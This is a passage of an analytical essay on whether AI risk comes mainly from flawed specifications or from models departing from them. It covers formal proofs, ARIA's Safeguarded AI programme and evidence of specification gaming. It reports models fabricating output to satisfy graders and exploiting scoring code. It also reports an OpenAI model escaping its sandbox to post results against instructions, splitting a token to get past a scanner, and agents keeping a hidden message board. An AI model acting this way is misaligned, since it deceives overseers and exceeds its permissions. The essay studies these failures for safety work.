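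He expected AI to prove theorems as well as a doctoral graduate by 2026, and AI has since gone well beyond that. Dickson agreed that AI would help with proofs, but they disagreed about whether it would help as much with models and specifications. AI's weaker results on specifications in 2026 suggest that Dickson was right to consider them separately from proofs.

### Does every safe system have a proof?

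Tegmark and Omohundro also offer a general argument from logic. Gödel's completeness theorem concerns a set of axioms T and a statement φ. In logic, a "model" of T is any mathematical structure in which all the axioms are true. The theorem reads:

if φ is true in every model of T, then φ has a proof from T

In "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI", Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way.

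The theorem implies that if φ has no proof, it is false in some model of T, but that model need not be the real world. Suppose the engineers leave out the axiom that patients retain at most 80 percent of the drug. They can no longer prove that c stays below 10, because the remaining axioms allow a patient who retains 95 percent. If no such patient exists, the system is still safe, and the lack of a proof shows only that the axioms omit a fact about patients.

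A proof of safety can also exist for a dangerous system. The original axioms imply that c stays at or below 10, but they are false for the patient with failing kidneys. To infer safety from a proof, people also need to know that the real world is a model of T, and Gödel's theorem does not establish this.

The argument works best for a computer on its own. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that even the largest computer has a finite number of states. If the axioms describe the computer completely, any property of its behaviour either can be proved or can actually be violated. The proof may still be far too long to find, since a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,466 possible states. A description of the computer that controls a DNA machine also doesn't cover the person who receives the DNA.

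### Does undecidability rule it out?

Others make the opposite objection, that mathematics makes verification impossible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Similar results apply to most interesting questions about what programs do, so no verifier can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe.

Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify every program, because engineers can design theirs to be verifiable. Consider a program that takes a whole number and follows the halving-and-tripling rule of the Collatz conjecture until it reaches 1. To prove that it always stops, a verifier would have to prove the conjecture. If the programmer adds a counter that ends the program after 1,000 steps, the proof is trivial, but the program gives up on any number that needs more steps.

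A verifier can also reject any program it can't prove safe. Turing's result means that it will sometimes reject a safe program, but it never has to accept an unsafe one. Undecidability therefore limits how useful a verifier can be, but doesn't make it unsound, so Omohundro's reply succeeds for software and hardware that people design. It doesn't extend to human bodies or economies, which nobody designed to be easy to verify. Engineers can put a verifiable program around a trained network, as in the dosing example, but only if they know which outputs to block.

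### What became of the British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, the programme originally aimed in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

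The original plan was to build the mathematical tools, train AI to use them through an £18 million project, and develop applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on applications by April 2025.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million project shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the project was meant to develop would "come online soon by default", and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no team. He wanted to spend more on the tools instead. As a first demonstration, he proposed a formally verified firewall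 to protect power grids and water systems that now communicate over the internet.

Dalrymple also hoped AI companies would train their models on such tasks, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. Lean's soundness bugs show that cheating a proof checker is still possible.

ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. According to the programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, these applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, another contributor to the 2024 proposal, has replaced him as director.

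Ammann says the programme changed direction because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann does not cite difficulty in building world models as a reason, but the new targets need much simpler ones, which fits the critics' predictions about where proofs would be useful.

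ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, covers only "pure cyber" attacks, which consist entirely of sending data to a system. It argues that if engineers specify everything a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, an attacker has nothing left to find. This scope excludes attacks that rely on deceived staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks.

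Even within that scope, ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real attacks, and assumptions in the trusted computing base may fail. It therefore planned to pay an independent team to attack each verified system. These attacks should provide direct evidence about what the proofs do not cover. Projects run in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week of attacks, and one week to review the results and choose the next target.

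By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Theoretical work on world models also continues. ARIA's list of funded projects, *Safeguarded AI*, includes 22 on theory. One of them, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, studies danger scores like the one described above, which mathematicians call supermartingale certificates.

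Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme develops ways for people to inspect them. She also discusses Dickson's point that someone who receives a proof needs a reason to believe it is about the system in front of them.

The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, which would again require models of the physical world. Ammann has not settled how quickly that can happen or whether to open another funding round for it.

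## Which risk dominates for advanced AI?

Which risk is larger depends mainly on whether developers can make an AI system follow a specification reliably. Nobody can yet do this for the most capable models, so implementation risk probably dominates now. If better training or proofs make this possible, most of the remaining risk will come from the specification. Researchers disagree about whether people can write a good enough specification, whether training can make a model follow one, and whether separating the two risks is useful.

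### An illustrative calculation

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an AI system causes a disaster because its specification is wrong, and a 10 percent chance that it causes one by departing from its specification. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out false assumptions. Adding the two risks gives an upper limit of 11 percent. Now suppose a proof cuts implementation risk to 0.01 percent:

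| | Design risk | Implementation risk | Total | Design share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof | 1% | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| No proof, better specification | 0.5% | 10% | 10.5% | 5% |
| Proof | 1% | 0.01% | 1.01% | 99% |
| Proof and better specification | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.51% | 98% |

The proof raises design risk's share of the total from 9 percent to 99 percent, although the specification is as good as before, because it removes nearly all the other risk.

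The value of a better specification also depends on whether there is a proof. Halving design risk nearly halves the total risk with a proof, but lowers it only from 11 percent to 10.5 percent without one. Even a perfect specification would leave a 10 percent risk if there were no proof.

The 0.01 percent figure is open to doubt. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated risk is the probability of harm only if the argument behind the calculation is correct. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the proof has a serious flaw, such as describing a different version of the system from the one that is running, and that such a flaw would return implementation risk to 10 percent. Implementation risk then averages 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.11 percent. That is about eleven times the original figure, though design risk would still make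 up 90 percent of the total risk.

### Is good conduct harder to specify than security?

People who expect design risk to dominate usually assume that developers will eventually make AI systems reliable. They add that good conduct is very hard to specify, that a capable system will find the gaps in any specification, and that every copy of the system will have the same gaps.

Luke Muehlhauser argued in 2013 that good conduct is much harder to specify than security. He wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He thought that specifying "friendliness", his term for an AI system's good conduct, requires a lot of philosophy, and that people are notoriously bad at philosophy. The history of cryptography supports the comparison. Experts have published security definitions that left out real attacks, even though they had a public standard and a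 narrow purpose, and good conduct has no such standard.

Muehlhauser still wanted proofs. He summed up MIRI's view as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and thought that without a proof it definitely wouldn't. One reason was that an AI system might rewrite itself many times. If each of 10,000 rewrites had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a harmful error, at least one error would be almost certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had pointed out that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the logic is consistent, so errors need not build up. But if every rewrite is proven to preserve the specification, the rewrites will also preserve any mistake in it.

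Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, gives a stronger version of the argument, based on three problems in philosophy:

- Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep conviction or a passing whim, and the training data look the same.
- Some values have no common measure. A reward puts every outcome on one scale, but the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality can't all be ranked that way.
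- AI systems change the world that their specifications describe. "Transparency" might mean giving clear explanations, until a model can give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer.

Spizzirri argues that solving any one of these problems requires solving the others first. For example, a developer can't learn values from people's choices unless those choices agree. Updating the specification regularly doesn't help, because each update has the same problems.

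This argument is convincing against a specification that has to rank every possible outcome, but less so against one that rules out a few disasters, since people who disagree about liberty and equality can still agree that an AI system should not disable its monitors. Spizzirri accepts that current methods have great practical value, and claims only that they can't solve the whole problem. Joe Carlsmith makes a related reply to pessimists in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, arguing that developers don't need to give AI systems, especially those of intermediate ability, long-term goals that people would be happy to see optimised extremely hard.

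### Searching for gaps and sharing errors

A powerful search for plans can exploit errors in a specification as well as errors in a world model. Let G be how good a plan really is, M the score that the specification gives it, and ξ the error in the score:

M = G + ξ

Suppose G is always between 0 and 10, while ξ is usually close to zero but very rarely reaches several hundred. A modest search might find a plan that scores 8, and that plan is probably good. A more powerful search might find a plan that scores 500, but at least 490 of those points come from error.

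*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) connects this to recent mathematical work on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. In these results, further optimisation stays useful if extreme errors are rarer than extremely good plans. If extreme errors are more common, higher scores eventually provide no information about quality, and in some cases the plans get worse as their scores rise.

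Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI and want to limit how far developers optimise such systems. But the theorems cover only certain families of probability distributions, and Maier and colleagues admit that nobody can measure ξ for a goal that can't be written down. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show which case applies.

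Experiments confirm that language models exploit gaps. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings where an unintended action scores well. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty. The model can tell from the prompt that the grading program only checks that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program and made up a summary of the missing article.

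All the leading models they tested did something like this in most of the settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that the training raised the rate of exploitation by 32 to 170 percent. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because before the training some of the models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Telling models not to exploit a particular weakness, or letting them give up, reduced the rate substantially but not to zero.

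It is less clear that the problem grows with ability. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that exploits have become more sophisticated but that studies disagree about their frequency. Two studies found that more capable models generally cheat more, though each found an exception in one company's models. On the benchmark SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. If that result held widely, and graders were still as flawed as before, it would be strong evidence against the claim that better optimisers make specification errors more dangerous.

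To see the argument from shared errors, suppose three copies of a system vote on each decision. If each is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If a faulty specification makes them all wrong on the same decisions, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, and adding more copies doesn't help.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a similar effect. They divide a model's errors into variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next, and bias, the part that doesn't. When they averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to the same science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. They divide bias further into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers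 intended. They worry that as greater ability removes the other errors, the second gap would dominate where objectives are poor. Their experiments don't test this, because the tasks had clear right answers.

An error is more dangerous when every copy of a system shares it, but this is true of both design and implementation errors. If a model with a perfect specification learns the wrong goal, that goal is stored in its weights. Every copy has the same weights, so all the copies would fail together.

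### Can training make a model follow a specification?

Much of the evidence about cheating also supports the opposite view. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR reports that leading models exploited errors in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. METR also reports that the models showed they knew users didn't want this, and rejected cheating when asked about it. Rogero reproduces METR's results for one task. A model cheated 80 percent of the time with the original instructions, 80 percent when asked not to cheat, and 95 percent when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended.

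A clearer specification would not have helped much here, because the model had already received a clear one. The scoring code rewarded the wrong thing, which was a design failure by its author. But the user's instruction was right and the model violated it, which was an implementation failure.

The case for implementation risk rests on the claim that training can't reliably make a model follow any specification, good or bad. Maier and colleagues support this with a standard result from machine learning. The difference between a trained model's loss, which measures how badly it does, and the lowest possible loss is the sum of three errors:

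excess loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent every function. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet. Optimisation error arises because training stops before reaching the best weights. A model satisfies its objective perfectly only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice.

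This proves less than it seems to, because an error above zero may still be tiny. A classifier that mislabels one image in a billion has not satisfied its objective, but the error would not matter in practice. Estimation error is the most worrying kind, because a small average error can hide terrible behaviour in rare situations, such as when a network pursues a wrongly learned goal.

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 post on the blog Windows on Theory, that alignment should mean following a written specification as reliably as the stakes require. But he added that nobody knew how to achieve this.

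*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a clear failure of this kind. An internal OpenAI model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on the public site GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the software meant to cut it off from the internet, and submitted its results to GitHub.

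Yoav Hollander, who founded the testing company Foretellix, analyses the incident in *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026). OpenAI's Model Spec already gave the company's instruction priority over the contest's, and required models to ask before taking an irreversible action if the instructions were unclear. No new requirement was necessary, so under the repair rule this was an implementation failure. OpenAI's public tests had 47 prompts for the general rule about whose instructions take priority, but none for the clause about authority that a user delegates to other material. OpenAI also has internal tests, which outsiders can't inspect.

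Ordinary software faults made these failures worse. OpenAI's sandbox had a hole. In another incident, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it later. Hollander reports in Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had also been running a hidden message board inside an internal package repository since early May. The company wiped the board in July without knowing it existed, and the agents rebuilt it within days. A proof could help with some of these faults, because a sandbox is ordinary code with a fairly clear specification.

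But specification errors also contributed. Hollander notes that some of OpenAI's incidents began with test tasks that broken links had made impossible, and the agents had no clear instructions for that situation. A single incident can therefore start with a specification error and become serious because a model ignores other instructions that were sound.

The best reply is that implementation failures of this kind may be temporary. OpenAI paused the model, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. In one of Hägele and colleagues' experiments, small networks learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest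 point of a curve. Larger networks learned the right target faster than they learned to move towards it consistently. On this evidence, systematic departures from the objective could shrink as models improve.

The same study gives reasons for doubt. The longer models reasoned or acted, the more their errors varied from one attempt to the next. Averaging over several attempts can reduce this variation, but an AI system acting in the world often can't undo a mistake and try again.

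A fair test would be to choose a rule, train a model to follow it, and let independent testers set long, unfamiliar tasks in which breaking the rule is advantageous. If increasingly capable models kept passing, the case for implementation risk would lose its main premise.

### Achiam's call for specifications and Byrnes's answer

Some engineers think the balance between the risks depends on how much work people put into specifications and components. In 2022 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called writing a specification the most important thing AI safety researchers could do, and complained that almost none of them agreed. He imagined hundreds of pages describing how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error people would tolerate. A year earlier, he had called the rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of smart people had ever made.

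Barak makes a similar proposal. He points out that countries run on hundreds of thousands of pages of law rather than a few principles, and that large programs depend on detailed contracts between their parts. Where the rules are unclear, he wants an AI system to do what ordinary people would find reasonable, much as a jury would. This answers part of Spizzirri's objection, because a jury can reach a verdict without ranking every human value.

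Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, replied to Achiam in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026). His former colleagues built parts for submarine-launched missiles and for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part had to do, such as report a measurement every few milliseconds with limited noise. They also understood how the parts worked well enough to predict their test results in detail.

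Byrnes argues that nobody can write such a specification for the kind of AI that companies most want to build. He imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as successfully as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. The AI would be valuable because it could do things its makers had not thought of.

Byrnes argues against specifying only what the AI must not do. An AI that obeys the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it instead obeys their spirit, the list could be a single rule, "Don't do bad things." He sees no reason why it would be easier to make an AI follow the spirit of 300 pages than of that one rule.

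The first half of the dilemma is strong, and the evidence of cheating supports it, but the second half goes too far. A well-meaning system would still need more than good intentions to know, for example, whether OpenAI's instruction or the contest's should take priority. In a comment on *Coverage-Driven Alignment*, Hollander similarly argues that relying on an AI's good character leaves the specification unwritten for cases like price-fixing. However, OpenAI's incident also supports Byrnes, because the company had written the relevant rule and the model still broke it.

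Byrnes thinks Achiam's engineering standards are the minimum for a system that has to work the first time in a new situation, and that AI companies are nowhere near meeting them. He guesses that a useful specification would describe an AI's motivation or disposition, but admits that he doesn't know how to write one.

Commenters on Byrnes's essay defended a more limited approach. One suggested making a model resist certain attacks 99.99 percent of the time, without trying to solve every problem of large systems. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Another commenter thought that if 0.1 percent of the AIs in a data centre behaved badly, the others could help control them. This works only if the other AIs don't share the bad behaviour. Troynikov proposed limiting the computing power and electricity an AI uses, because engineers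 can measure both.

Narrow specifications seem the best target for proofs. Proving that a system never uses more than 10 kilowatts requires a simple model of the power supply and no theory of good conduct. But this guarantee is weak, since a system can send a harmful message using very little electricity. Several narrow guarantees can make a disaster less likely, but only if someone has worked out which limits a dangerous plan would have to break.

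Time is a further difficulty. Barak notes that airlines now have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of about 100. He expects there to be much less time to make AI safer.

Byrnes's objection would look much weaker if models followed detailed rules as often as they did in testing, even after their tasks and environment had changed a great deal. But if systems built from well-tested parts kept failing in new settings, engineers would have less reason to expect a set of narrow specifications to make the whole system safe.

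### Is misalignment just a bug?

Hollander proposes to treat most misalignment, whatever its source, as a bug that testing can find. In Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), he draws on decades of testing computer chips and self-driving cars. He describes six ways in which a future medical AI could go wrong:

- It marks borderline symptoms as resolved because this earns reward and nobody ruled it out.
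- It learns to be careful when a doctor is present instead of when a case is severe, because the two went together in training.
- It recommends an expensive treatment because of its reward, and sincerely believes the medical reasons it gives.
- It knowingly cuts corners for reward.
- It cuts corners and hides this where it expects someone to check.
- It pursues a hidden goal over a long period and adapts to the tests themselves.

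Hollander thinks the first five are enough like bugs that systematic testing would help. For the second, testers would record severity and supervision separately, then try severe cases with no doctor present. He calls a list of such combinations a coverage map. For the GitHub incident, a simple map might combine three sources of instructions, two kinds of action (reversible and irreversible) and three stages of a task (early, middle and late). Testers can then see which of the 18 combinations they have never tried.

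In August he set out a repair procedure based on such a map:

1. Go back to the last saved version of the model that behaved well.
2. Train it on examples of good behaviour for each combination.
3. Test every combination and train more where it fails.
4. Put the model through long reinforcement learning and test it again.
5. Repair any new failures, or return to the version from before the reinforcement learning and repeat it.
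6. Release the model only if the results are good enough.

Developers can run most of this loop without first deciding whether a failure came from the design or the implementation, which helps when the two are mixed. They need the distinction when they have to repair something. Adding a sentence to the Model Spec would not have fixed the model that posted to GitHub, and more training on a flawed reward would not fix the medical AI that marks symptoms as resolved. Hollander also separates the two kinds of bug, and says that in his experience specification bugs are the ones that kill people. His example is a delivery robot that blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a road crossing by standing still, which nobody had thought to specify as dangerous.

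The loop also requires people to survive each failure and learn from it. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. This was harmless, but it shows that even a small action can be hard to reverse. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that the difficulty is getting it right on the first critical try. Byrnes compares gradual testing to setting off larger and larger nuclear bombs to find out whether one will ignite the atmosphere. A safe test at one size doesn't show that the next size is safe.

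To deal with irreversible errors, Hollander proposes testing before release and stopping at the first sign of trouble. That helps if dangerous behaviour appears in a weaker form first, and if someone is looking for it. OpenAI missed the message board for about two months because, as he points out, there was no check for such a thing.

Concealment is a harder problem. Hollander accepts that testing a finished model's behaviour isn't enough if the model recognises tests and adapts to them. When testers stop finding bugs, the remaining risk may be low, the tests may have stopped being useful, or the model may be hiding something. A commenter on *When is misalignment just a bug?* argued that for a sufficiently capable model, the only condition that matters is whether it is being tested, and that a test can't examine how the model behaves outside one.

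He replied that deception probably develops gradually during training, so testers could check earlier saved versions of the model for signs of it. They could also vary the clues that reveal a test and measure the effect of each. He conceded that the first method works only if deception does develop gradually and the early versions can't yet recognise the test.

His proposal would be much less appealing if researchers found a model that deceived its testers but saw no sign of deception in any earlier version. The evidence so far is more favourable to him. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or excessive actions to finish them or appear to finish them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme action to gain long-term power, but it found that people could disable or fool real monitoring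 systems, so such a case might have gone unnoticed.
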